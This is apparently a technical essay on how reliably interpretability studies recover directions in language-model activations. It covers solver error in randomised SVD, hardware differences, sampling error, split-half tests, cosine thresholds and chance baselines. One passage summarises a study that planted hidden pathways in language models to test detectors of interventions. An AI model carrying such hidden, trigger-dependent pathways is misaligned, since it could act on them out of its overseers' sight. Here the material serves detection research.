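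bamdad gives no singular values for the weak concepts, but a flat spectrum would explain the pattern. If a concept barely affects the activations, the differences between paired prompts consist mostly of other variation, and no direction stands far above the rest. If the solver's errors were independent, as in the example above, cosines of 0.52 and 0.90 between runs would imply cosines of about 0.72 and 0.95 with the exact vector. The case also shows that scikit-learn's defaults, which are more careful than PyTorch's, can fail on real activations.

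Solver error of this size can also distort the other checks. If a researcher splits the prompts in half and runs the unseeded PCA on each half, the cosine between the resulting eigenvectors will be low even if the two halves contain nearly the same information. The researcher may then wrongly attribute the difference to the prompts.

### Fixing the seed or fixing the error

Setting a seed is the easiest response, but it only makes the run repeatable, not more accurate. In the last row of the table, a scikit-learn user with seed 0 would get the same vector every time, but its cosine with the exact vector would be only about 0.68. A fixed seed can also hide the disagreement between runs that would have revealed the error. Anyone who keeps the randomised solver should run it with several seeds first, then fix one so that others can reproduce the result.

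An exact solver is accurate and repeatable on a given machine, and it often takes little compute. The exact SVD of 300 prompts at width 4,096 takes a few billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in less than a second. For a large sample, such as a million token positions, a researcher can add up the covariance matrix batch by batch without holding all the activations in memory. At width 4,096 the matrix takes up about 134 megabytes in double precision, and an ordinary computer can find all its eigenvectors in seconds to a minute. According to the scikit-learn documentation, working from the covariance matrix is less numerically stable when the singular values span a wide range. This mainly affects the smallest components, which interpretability studies seldom report.

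More iterations also improve accuracy. With r = 0.9 in the example above, raising q from 7 to 17 would lift scikit-learn's typical cosine with the exact vector from 0.68 to 0.99. scikit-learn's documentation recommends increasing oversampling before adding iterations, which suits spectra that eventually decay. The spectrum here is flat, so using 50 random vectors instead of 11 would raise the cosine only to 0.91 and take twice as much computation as the extra iterations. Even 17 iterations with 11 vectors take 396 multiplications of a vector by the matrix or its transpose, more than the 300 that would recover the whole matrix. An exact solver is therefore the better choice at this size.

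Some matrices are too large for an exact solver. A Jacobian from one token position to another at width 4,096, like those of Fernando and Guitchounts, is manageable. A Jacobian covering every position of a 1,000-token prompt is about 4.1 million by 4.1 million, and would take up 67 terabytes in single precision. Kernels built from gradients with respect to the weights can also be too large. In parameter space, a model with seven billion weights gives a matrix with seven billion rows. Lin's kernel avoids this by using one row per data point, but treating every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary as a separate output would turn 1,000 data points into 128 million rows.

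Randomised SVD only needs to multiply vectors by a matrix and its transpose, and automatic differentiation can do this for a Jacobian without forming the full matrix. Krylov methods, such as the Lanczos algorithm, use the same products. Halko and colleagues note that they are sometimes more accurate for the same amount of computation, but less stable and harder to run in parallel. scikit-learn offers one Krylov solver, ARPACK, which also starts from a random vector. By default it runs until it converges to machine precision, so its seed normally has a negligible effect.

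Researchers who must stop the solver early can still estimate the error. For a unit vector v and a symmetric matrix C, let ρ = vᵀCv. The difference Cv − ρv is zero if v is an exact eigenvector, and computing it takes one more multiplication by C. For scikit-learn's vector in the last row of the table, the length of this difference is about 11% of ρ, which clearly shows that the solver has not converged. For whole subspaces, *Efficient Bounds and Estimates for Canonical Angles in Randomized Subspace Approximations* (2022) gives ways to bound and estimate the principal angles without the true singular vectors. A paper that reports singular vectors of a very large matrix could include such an estimate alongside the seed.

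### The same seed on another GPU

Even with the same code and seed, different hardware can change the result. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied interventions that replace part of a model's activations to change its answer. They added hidden pathways to language models that stay inactive on all the benchmark prompts, so they would know when an intervention produced the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. They tested how well various scores detect these cases, using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a true case above a false one (0.5 is chance).

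Liu and Chen ran one GPT-2 configuration on a consumer GPU and again on an Nvidia H20, with the same code, settings and seed. Among successful interventions, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51 for one existing detection method and from 0.86 to 0.76 for their own main detector. The number of successes that relied on a planted pathway fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. Scores computed over all interventions, with a different definition of a true case, changed by at most 0.05.

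The paper attributes the differences to SVD bases and to distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction to control the model's answer. One repeat of one configuration cannot separate the two causes. The result shows that a pipeline containing an SVD can be sensitive to hardware, but it doesn't show how far any singular vector turned, because the AUROCs are several steps removed from any eigenvector.

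Rounding alone should hardly move a well-separated eigenvector. GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, and each order rounds differently. Suppose these differences build up to a millionth of the leading eigenvalue, which is a generous allowance for single precision. If the eigengap is 1% of that eigenvalue, the bound from Yu and colleagues limits the eigenvector's rotation to about 0.01 degrees. The bound gives no useful limit for directions with nearly equal singular values, even with an exact solver.

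Liu and Chen drew half of their planted directions from the 200 lowest-variance principal components of a layer's input, where neighbouring singular values are probably very close. A small rounding difference can rotate these components, and if the code builds each direction from random weights on them, the same seed then plants a different pathway. The random numbers can also differ between machines, because PyTorch's randomised SVD draws its test matrix on whichever device holds the data, and the same seed gives different numbers on a CPU and a GPU. Researchers who depend on low-variance directions should publish the computed vectors, because others may be unable to regenerate them from the code and seed.

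## How much does the choice of prompts change the result?

An exact solver removes numerical error but not sampling error, which is the difference between the covariance matrix of one set of prompts and that of all prompts of the same kind. Sampling error can be large in interpretability work because researchers often use only a few hundred prompts to estimate directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

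### Fewer prompts than dimensions

After centring, a covariance matrix computed from n prompts has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. With 300 prompts at width 4,096, the estimated variance is exactly zero in 3,797 perpendicular directions, however much the activations vary there. All of the sample's variance falls in the other 299 directions, so their eigenvalues come out too large. For pure noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, 512 prompts at the same width give non-zero eigenvalues between about 3.3 and 14.7. They decline steadily when plotted in order, and the first few could be mistaken for real components.

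The spiked covariance model adds one real component to this noise. The variance is 1 + ℓ along one true direction and 1 along every other, so ℓ is the strength of the signal in noise units. Let γ be the width divided by the number of prompts. A standard result from random matrix theory gives the squared cosine between the leading sample eigenvector and the true direction:

cos² = (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ) if ℓ > √γ, and 0 otherwise

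The denominator comes from a simpler problem, in which the researcher already knows how strongly each prompt expresses the signal and averages the activations with those strengths as weights. The average contains the true direction with squared length ℓ and random noise with squared length γ, so cos² is ℓ/(ℓ + γ), which equals 1/(1 + γ/ℓ). PCA has to estimate the strengths from the same noisy data, which multiplies cos² by 1 − γ/ℓ². If the signal is too weak, this factor reaches zero and the leading eigenvector is only noise.

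The table applies the formula to a model of width 4,096 with ℓ = 10.

| Prompts | γ | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two disjoint samples of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 164 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 100 | 41 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 512 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With 512 prompts, the leading eigenvector is still 44 degrees from the true direction. The true variance along that direction is 11, less than the largest noise eigenvalue of 14.7, but PCA can detect the signal because sampling error inflates its eigenvalue too, to about 19.8. The bound from Yu and colleagues gives no guarantee here, because the noise alone makes the norm of the error matrix at least 13.7, while the eigengap is only 10.

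The formula is exact only in the limit where the width and the number of prompts are both very large. It also assumes independent prompts, noise with equal variance in every direction, few extreme values, and either one signal direction or several with clearly different strengths. Language model activations violate most of these assumptions to some degree. Prompts from one template are not independent samples of language, a few prompts with huge activations can dominate a covariance matrix, and real eigenvalues decline gradually instead of levelling off at a common value. The numbers in the table therefore give a rough idea of the size of the problem but do not predict the result for a particular model.

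A rougher rule also covers uneven noise. If the leading direction holds a share p of the total variance and no other direction comes close, cos² is about np/(np + 1 − p) for n prompts. Width matters only through its effect on p. With 100 prompts, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.98 if the direction holds 20% of the variance, and about 0.71 if it holds 1%. In the 1% case, 1,000 prompts raise the cosine to about 0.95. So 300 prompts may be plenty for a dominant first component but far too few for the tenth.

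The leading eigenvector is harder to estimate when the second-largest eigenvalue is close to the largest. For roughly Gaussian data, estimating it from n prompts typically rotates it toward or away from the second eigenvector by an angle whose tangent is √(λ₁λ₂/n)/(λ₁ − λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues. If λ₂ is 90% of λ₁, this rotation alone is typically about 29 degrees with 300 prompts.

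### Split halves and overlapping subsamples

Researchers don't know the true direction, so they compare estimates with each other. As with two solver seeds, the errors from two disjoint samples are independent and almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the two estimates is about the square of each estimate's cosine with the true direction. In the table, the estimates from two samples of 512 prompts therefore have a cosine of only 0.51, and those from two samples of 4,096 have a cosine of 0.90.

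A split-half test uses the agreement between two halves of a sample to estimate how close each half's vector is to the true direction. If two halves of 512 prompts each agree at 0.51, each half's vector has a cosine of about √0.51 = 0.71 with the true direction. The vector from all 1,024 prompts has a cosine of about 0.83, so the split-half score understates the quality of the full sample's vector. Taking the square root is valid only if the two halves' errors are independent. A study that uses every token position as a row should therefore split by document, because otherwise neighbouring tokens from one document would end up in both halves.

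Many studies instead draw random subsamples from one pool, which is convenient but raises the agreement between the eigenvectors. If each subsample contains 80% of the pool, a prompt in one has an 80% chance of being in the other, so two subsamples share 80% of their prompts on average. Most of the error is then common to both, and the two errors are far from perpendicular.

The effect of overlap between subsamples is easy to calculate for a mean-difference vector, such as a steering vector. If the differences are pure noise, the vectors from two disjoint halves of the prompts have a cosine of about 0, but those from two 80% subsamples have a cosine of about 0.80. For a leading eigenvector with ℓ = 10 and a pool of 512 prompts at width 4,096, the same kind of calculation gives a cosine of about 0.88 between two 80% subsamples, even though each subsample's eigenvector has a cosine of only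 0.67 with the true direction. Eigenvectors from disjoint halves of the same pool would have a cosine of 0.32.

Bootstrap samples also overlap. Researchers draw each one from the pool with replacement until it matches the pool's size, so it contains about 63% of the distinct prompts. Mean-difference vectors computed from two such samples have a cosine of about 0.5 even when there is no signal, so the raw cosine does not measure how well a new set of prompts would reproduce the vector. Overlapping samples can still be useful for estimating a standard error if the researcher allows for the overlap.

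### A split-half test on gradient covariance

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) describes a subspace that looked convincing but failed on new prompts. The paper examines whether adding random noise to stored residual-stream vectors can hide a user's text without ruining the model's predictions. To find the directions that affect predictions most, Bell takes the gradient of the next-token loss at a middle layer, one gradient per text prefix, and computes the 128 leading eigenvectors of the gradient covariance.

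In Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, those 128 directions accounted for more than 99% of the gradient energy (the sum of the squared gradient lengths) over 200 prefixes. That would mean about 3% of the dimensions account for nearly all the sensitivity. To check, Bell took 400 distinct prefixes per model from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, split them into two sets of 200, and computed the directions separately for each set.

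| Model | Width | First half's energy in its own 128 directions | Second half's energy in its own 128 directions | Second half's energy in the first half's directions | Expected for 128 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 99.3% | 98.8% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5,120 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

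Each half's energy is almost perfectly concentrated in a few directions, but those directions differ between the halves. The first half's directions capture slightly more than twice as much of the second half's energy as random directions would, so they contain some information about the model, but very little.

The number of prefixes explains much of the apparent concentration. A covariance matrix from 200 gradients has at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues, and as Bell points out, the top 128 would hold 64% of the energy even if all 200 were equal. Differences in gradient length raise that share. If gradients from unrelated prefixes are nearly perpendicular, each one is almost an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue proportional to its squared length. The loss gradient is tiny whenever the model confidently predicts the correct next token, so the 128 prefixes with the longest gradients could easily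 account for 99% of the energy.

Bell concludes that the share of energy is robust across calibration sets but the individual eigenvectors are not. The share did reproduce in Mistral-7B, at 99.3% in one half of the prefixes and 98.8% in the other. But each half contains 200 prefixes, so both figures have the same upward bias, which depends on sample size and cannot be detected by comparing them.

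This bias also undermines the comparison between small and large models. Bell used 2,000 prefixes for models with up to about 3 billion parameters, but only 200 for the three large ones because of memory limits. The top 128 directions held between 53% and 67% of the energy in the six smaller models with reported figures, and about 99% in the large ones. Because model size and sample size changed together, the difference could come from either. Bell links high concentration to modern design choices and longer training, but TinyLlama, which shares those design choices, reached only 58% with 2,000 prefixes. Recomputing the smaller models' figures with 200 prefixes would take little compute and would show how much of the gap is due to the sample.

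The instability also affects how to interpret Bell's interventions. Removing the 128 directions from Mistral-7B's residual stream changed its next-token predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.065 nats, whereas removing everything else changed them by 5.29 nats. This difference may not mean that the 128 directions have a special role. On average, 128 random directions would hold about 3% of a vector's squared length, so removing them might also do little harm, and keeping only them would discard the other 97%. Bell advises readers to treat such results as descriptions of the calibration sample unless the prefixes far outnumber the dimensions.

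### Larger samples and smaller spaces

Leading eigenvectors can be very stable when the matrix is small. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran PCA on susceptibilities in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. A susceptibility describes how the loss associated with small changes to one attention head's weights would respond if the data contained slightly more of a given token in its context. Each row of the data matrix is a token and each column is one of the eight heads in a layer, so each eigenvector has only eight entries.

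The researchers repeated the analysis on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They chart the spread of the loadings but don't give cosines, and they judge the spread small enough to support their interpretations. The spiked model also predicts a small spread. With eight dimensions and at least 20,000 rows, γ is at most 0.0004, and even a signal with a tenth of the noise variance would give a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction.

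The lower components are also well separated relative to the sample size. In the second layer, the second and third components explain 0.39% and 0.11% of the variance, and 20,000 independent tokens would mix them by only about 0.3 degrees. Tokens from the same text are not fully independent, but 0.3 degrees leaves a large margin. The ten draws varied only the tokens, so they do not test the effect of the random sampling of weights that the method also needs.

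A vision model is a closer comparison with Bell because the matrix again comes from gradients. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) wanted to measure how different two images look to people. They computed the Jacobian J of an image encoder's output with respect to one image patch's features near the start of the network, averaged JᵀJ over images and patches, and kept the leading 64 of 384 eigenvectors. The full calculation used 100 images.

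Fits to disjoint sets of 50 images had a subspace overlap of 0.94 to 0.96 with the full fit, against 0.17 for random subspaces. These overlaps are inflated because the full fit includes the 50 images in each set. They still imply that any two fits to opposite halves overlap by at least 0.75, because √(1 − overlap) behaves like a distance, so two subspaces close to the full fit must be fairly close to each other.

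Saini and colleagues used 100 images, fewer than Bell's 200 prefixes, but got far more data from each one. They took four crops per image, 256 patches per crop and eight random combinations of the encoder's outputs, which gave about 819,000 gradients in a space of width 384. Bell had 200 gradients in a space of width 4,096 or 5,120.

The 819,000 gradients are not independent, because many come from the same input. Saini and colleagues split the expected squared error of their matrix into V_content/n + V_probe/(nP), where n is the number of independent inputs and P is the number of random output combinations per input. Raising P reduces only the second term. Similarly, recording every token of ten documents in a language model gives thousands of rows, but from only ten documents. Images seem to resemble each other enough that using few of them is a minor problem in the vision encoder, where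 even a fit to a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with the 100-image fit.

The small eigengap makes the vision result more surprising. The 64th and 65th eigenvalues are both about 3% of the largest, so the boundary of the subspace is poorly determined and the Davis–Kahan bound is useless. Saini and colleagues prove, without assuming a gap, that the sensitivity lost by using the estimated subspace is at most twice the sum of the 64 largest singular values of the error matrix. Sampling error can swap directions near the boundary into or out of the subspace, but this loses very little sensitivity because their eigenvalues are almost equal. A study that requires only a good subspace can therefore use fewer samples than one that names each eigenvector.

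Changing the definition of the matrix had a much larger effect than changing the images. Measuring sensitivity at the next block of the network instead of the final output reduced the overlap with the original subspace to 0.51.

### Resampling and rewording

All of these tests draw new inputs of the same kind, and none deliberately changes the wording. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. If each wording has its own direction, adding prompts in one wording gives a more precise estimate of that wording's direction only.

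To separate the effect of wording from sampling error, researchers need a split-half baseline within each wording. Suppose vectors from independent samples in two wordings have a cosine of 0.45, and vectors from two samples of the same size within either wording have a cosine of 0.51. Dividing 0.45 by √(0.51 × 0.51) gives an estimated cosine of 0.88 between the two wordings' true directions, so most of the shortfall from 1 is sampling error. If the cosine within each wording were 0.99, the 0.45 would reflect a real difference between the wordings.

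Most of the evidence on rewording concerns steering vectors and circuits, not eigenvectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Within one prompt type, vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely, while those computed from 200 to 500 had pairwise cosines above 0.99. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, so two samples of 500 share at least half their examples on average, which raises the agreement between vectors from the largest samples.

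Steering vectors can converge this quickly because they are averages of labelled differences, so the contrast doesn't have to be discovered by PCA. For two disjoint samples of 200 to agree at 0.99, the individual differences need an average cosine of only about 0.58 with the true mean difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that higher agreement among the individual differences predicts more reliable steering.

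Braun and colleagues then kept the examples fixed and changed the prompt type. The resulting vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, and with 250 examples, sampling error is far too small to explain such differences. The seven prompt types differ in whether the prompt already includes the answer, begins with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or contains five worked examples. Some pairs therefore also differ in the token where the researchers recorded activations, which is the answer itself in some types and the last token before it in others. These changes go beyond simple paraphrase, so the cosine of 0.07 is not evidence that merely rewording a prompt can turn a vector by 86 degrees.

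The vectors pointed in different directions but had similar average effects on the model's answers, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Testing only their effect on behaviour would not have revealed the difference in direction.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) reports that redrawing the contrasting examples with other seeds left its steering vectors unchanged. The method averages selected feature directions from fixed, pre-trained sparse autoencoders, so new examples can change which features enter the average but not the directions themselves. This makes the test less demanding than recomputing a direction from raw activations.

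Researchers who study circuits distinguish more explicitly between resampling prompts and rewording them. A circuit is a subset of the connections between a model's components that accounts for the model's performance on a task. Researchers score each connection's importance over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. They compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

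Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this index for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It averaged 0.56 across bootstrap samples, 0.79 across newly generated datasets and 0.80 across paraphrased prompts. For circuits of equal size, about 72% of the connections match at 0.56 and about 89% at 0.80.

The figures do not establish that wording matters less than the choice of prompts. Resampling changed the result more than rewording did on average, but the averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, one of their three tasks. The gap between bootstrap samples and new datasets is also hard to attribute to sampling error, because for a simple average, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size.

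Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much larger effect of wording. They ran circuit discovery separately on each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no connections between groups. They saw the same dependence on templates in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks. They also tested models trained to have sparse connections, which might have forced one circuit to serve every template, but found no strong evidence that this helped.

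Both results may be correct, because Wu and colleagues compare circuits for individual prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues compare circuits derived from scores averaged over whole datasets. Averages over similar mixtures of wordings can agree even when the model processes each wording differently.

Wu and colleagues also show that the scoring method causes part of the resampling variance. A common method estimates a connection's importance by moving gradually from one input to another, averaging the gradient along the way and multiplying that average by the total change in activation. Their alternative weights the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. Across samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, the circuits it found overlapped at least as much as the common method's. Two samples of that size would share only about 10% of their prompts if drawn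 independently, so shared prompts cannot explain much of the agreement.

When a PCA mixes prompts from different templates, the leading eigenvector may mainly distinguish the templates. Suppose half the prompts use one template and half use another, and the mean activations of the two halves are 6 noise units apart. The difference adds a variance of 9 along the line between the means, almost as much as the signal of strength 10 in the earlier example. Such an eigenvector will reproduce well in every new sample that contains both templates. Subtracting each template's mean before PCA removes the difference between them. Researchers can then compute the eigenvector from all templates except one and compare it with the eigenvector from the template they left out.

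## What does a cosine threshold across repeats show?

Researchers usually treat eigenvectors from different runs as agreeing if their absolute cosine is above some threshold. The outcome depends on the threshold, which few studies justify, and on how researchers pair the vectors, which run they use as a reference and how many runs they have.

### The steps of the check

1. Repeat the calculation with one input changed, such as the solver seed or the prompt sample.
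2. Match each vector from one run with a vector from another.
3. Take the absolute cosine of each matched pair.
4. Summarise each vector's cosines, for example by their mean or minimum.
5. Call the vector reproducible if the summary exceeds the threshold.

The input changed in step 1 has to be able to affect the result. *DUNE* (2026), a study of a vision model, scores the stability of several methods, including PCA, over three runs on the same data. Most of the methods start from a random seed, but an exact PCA would return identical vectors every time, so a perfect score for PCA would only confirm that the data had not changed.

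There are three common ways to match vectors in step 2. Matching by rank pairs each eigenvector with the one of the same rank in the other run. This suits a claim about "the leading component", but eigenvectors with close eigenvalues can swap ranks, and the cosines then fall to nearly 0 even though both runs produced the same vectors. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each vector with the one from the other run that has the highest absolute cosine with it, so two vectors can end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute cosine.

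*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses two of these methods. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions, called features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. The paper reports how many features have a nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.7. It also gives a stricter count of features that Hungarian matching pairs with the same partner whether it uses encoder or decoder directions, with both cosines above 0.7.

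For the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching hardly matters at high thresholds. The squared cosines between a unit vector and a set of perpendicular unit vectors add up to at most 1, so no eigenvector can have two possible matches above 0.71. If a pair has a cosine of 0.9, neither vector can have a cosine above 0.44 with any other possible match. Breaking up the pair would remove 0.9 from the total that Hungarian matching maximises and add at most 0.87, so both methods keep it. SAE features are not perpendicular, so the two methods can disagree about them at any threshold.

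Some studies match descriptions instead of vectors. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) sampled varied responses to each of 20 prompts, ran PCA on the activations and automatically labelled the top two components with a style. Nine seeds gave 360 components. For 82.5% of them, a label with a text similarity of at least 0.65 reappeared in the top two. But two quite different directions could both separate formal from casual responses and get the same label. The 82.5% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often labels from unrelated prompts would match.

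The summary in step 4 can hide disagreement between repeats. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), a study of a weather model, resampled its data 1,000 times, averaged the resulting eigenvectors and took the cosine between this average and the original eigenvector. Averaging cancels independent errors, so even if each resampled vector had a cosine of 0.3 with the original, the average of 1,000 such vectors, with their signs aligned, would have a cosine of 0.995 with it. The mean or minimum of the individual cosines would reveal the disagreement.

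### Angles and reference runs

Cosines near 1 correspond to larger angles than many readers expect. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other.

| Threshold | Angle | Shared squared length | Lowest possible cosine between two runs that both just pass against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | 0.81 |
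| 0.99 | 8° | 98% | 0.96 |

The last column applies to studies that compare every run with one reference run. At a threshold of 0.9, two passing runs can each be 26 degrees from the reference on opposite sides. They are then 52 degrees apart, and their cosine is 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. At a threshold of 0.7, two passing runs can be perpendicular. These are worst cases. If the runs have independent errors around the exact vector, two that just pass at 0.9 typically have a cosine of 0.81 with each other.

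The choice of reference run can also change the result. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) used independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions rather than directions of greatest variance, and fitted it eight times from different starting points. For one model on Ukrainian text, six runs agreed on the direction of interest, while the other two correlated only with each other. Five of the seven other runs would pass the threshold if the reference were one of the six, but only one would pass if it were one of the two. Publishing all 28 pairwise cosines would show the two groups.

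Other studies use the vector from the full dataset as the reference. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from activations, and compared each probe's direction with the directions obtained from 200 bootstrap samples. It calls a direction stable if the mean cosine exceeds 0.8. In the first six layers, most moral concepts scored between 0.74 and 0.80, which the paper describes as borderline.

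A threshold of 0.8 is easier to reach here than it looks, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same data as the reference. The effect is easiest to calculate for a mean-difference vector. If the true vector has squared length 1 and sampling noise adds s, the full-data vector has squared length 1 + s. Bootstrapping adds the same amount of noise again, so the bootstrap vector has squared length 1 + 2s, and its cosine with the full-data vector is √((1 + s)/(1 + 2s)). This never falls below about 0.71, even if the vector is pure noise. A cosine of 0.8 implies s = 1.3, and vectors from two fresh samples of the same size would then have a cosine of only 1/(1 + s) = 0.44. Trained probes need not follow this formula exactly, but the early-layer scores may be close to what noise alone would produce.

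### Which thresholds do studies use?

Studies of SAE features often set an explicit cosine threshold. Several use 0.7, including *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which took the value from earlier work by Paulo and Belrose. *Invariant Atoms* reports the share of directions above 0.9, which ranged from 24% to 47% across its seven model families, but does not discard the rest.

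Thresholds seem to be much rarer for eigenvectors. Baker and colleagues say principal components must be stable across token samples before they can be interpreted, but they set no minimum. None of the eigenvector studies described so far gives a minimum cosine for interpreting a vector, so readers cannot tell how unstable a component would have had to be for the researchers to leave it out.

Most thresholds are chosen by convention. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) varied its threshold to see which conclusions depended on it. Raising the threshold lowered the share of features counted as stable for every type of SAE but didn't change how the types ranked. An arbitrary threshold can therefore still be useful for comparing methods, but a claim that most features are stable may depend on the threshold chosen.

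Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, chose cosine thresholds by how well they predicted whether matched features have similar effects on the model. In the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li removed an SAE feature and, separately, its match from an SAE trained with another seed, then compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed this removal test if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. In a development setting, the best predictors of a pass were a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. Li then applied this rule, with both thresholds unchanged, to three new settings. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed the removal test, and the rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting.

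A decoder cosine of 0.7 would be far too low for Li's purpose. At the layer where the feature is removed, the squared error relative to the first feature's contribution is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how closely the two features' activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.7, the error is at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 even if the activations agree perfectly, about twice Li's limit of 0.25. Meeting that limit requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87.

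The same reasoning can give a threshold for eigenvectors. Suppose a researcher removes the part of each centred activation that lies along an eigenvector, and wants the matching eigenvector from another run to remove the same part with a squared error of at most 0.25. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the absolute cosine would have to be at least 0.94. If nearly all the variance lay along the first eigenvector, 0.87 would be enough. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore reasonable for this purpose. However, the limit of 0.25 is a choice, and later layers may amplify small differences.

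Calibrated thresholds need rechecking in new models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) selected attention heads that help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, keeping those that gave at least 50 times as much attention to the relevant position as to a typical one. Xu chose the factor of 50 on one model, Pythia 410M, and later tested it on three models with about a billion active parameters. Removing the selected heads produced between 94% and 100% of the full effect, so the threshold transferred well, but the best value varied widely, from 10–30 in Pythia 1B to 100 or more in OLMo 1B.

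### How much agreement does chance produce?

A null distribution gives the cosines to expect when there is no real agreement. The simplest one uses pairs of independent random unit vectors. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the cosine z between two such vectors in d dimensions has a probability density proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). The cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 at width 4,096. More than 99.7% of random pairs have cosines within three standard deviations of 0.

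Many cosines are well above this null but well below any usual threshold, which shows that the vectors are clearly related but not the same. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors that make a model more likely to mention a hint given in its prompt, one for each of four kinds of hint. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four vectors had pairwise cosines between 0.49 and 0.82, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions.

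Searching for the best match raises the cosine expected by chance. The highest cosine among N random directions in a model of width d is roughly √(2 ln N / d), which is just under 0.08 for 131,000 SAE features at width 4,096. The chance level is higher in narrower models. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the average best-match cosine expected by chance and found it to be within 0.03% of simulated values at widths from 128 to 1,024. In a small transformer of width 128, SAEs from different seeds had an average best-match cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30.

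One-to-one matching has a similar effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared models of width 512 whose activations differed by what looked like a random rotation, and searched for the best pairing of their axes. The distances it reports imply that pairing raised the average cosine between axes from 0 to about 0.14. This increase came entirely from the search, not from real agreement between the axes.

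*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every stability score next to a baseline, the score of random dictionaries on the same measure. In short training runs, the SAEs' reconstruction error appeared to have converged while the similarity between their decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the baseline. Without the baseline, a reader might have mistaken the raw similarity for weak but real agreement.

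None of these nulls comes close to 0.9 at typical model widths. However, they all assume that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, and real activations are much more concentrated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors each layer adds to a Llama model's residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between adjacent layers' vectors on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, which is twice the value for random vectors in all 4,096 dimensions and matches that for random vectors in about 940.

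A shared mean inflates cosines far more. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between hidden states for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. Without centring, the first singular vector would roughly match the direction of the mean for almost any prompts, so the vectors from two unrelated prompt sets could pass a threshold of 0.9.

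A stricter null preserves structure unrelated to the claim and randomises the rest. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a score based on such a null for neurons that recur across GPT-2 training runs. The score is a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another run, minus its highest correlation with randomly rotated versions of that run's neurons. The rotation mixes the individual neurons but preserves the number of candidates and their combined activity.

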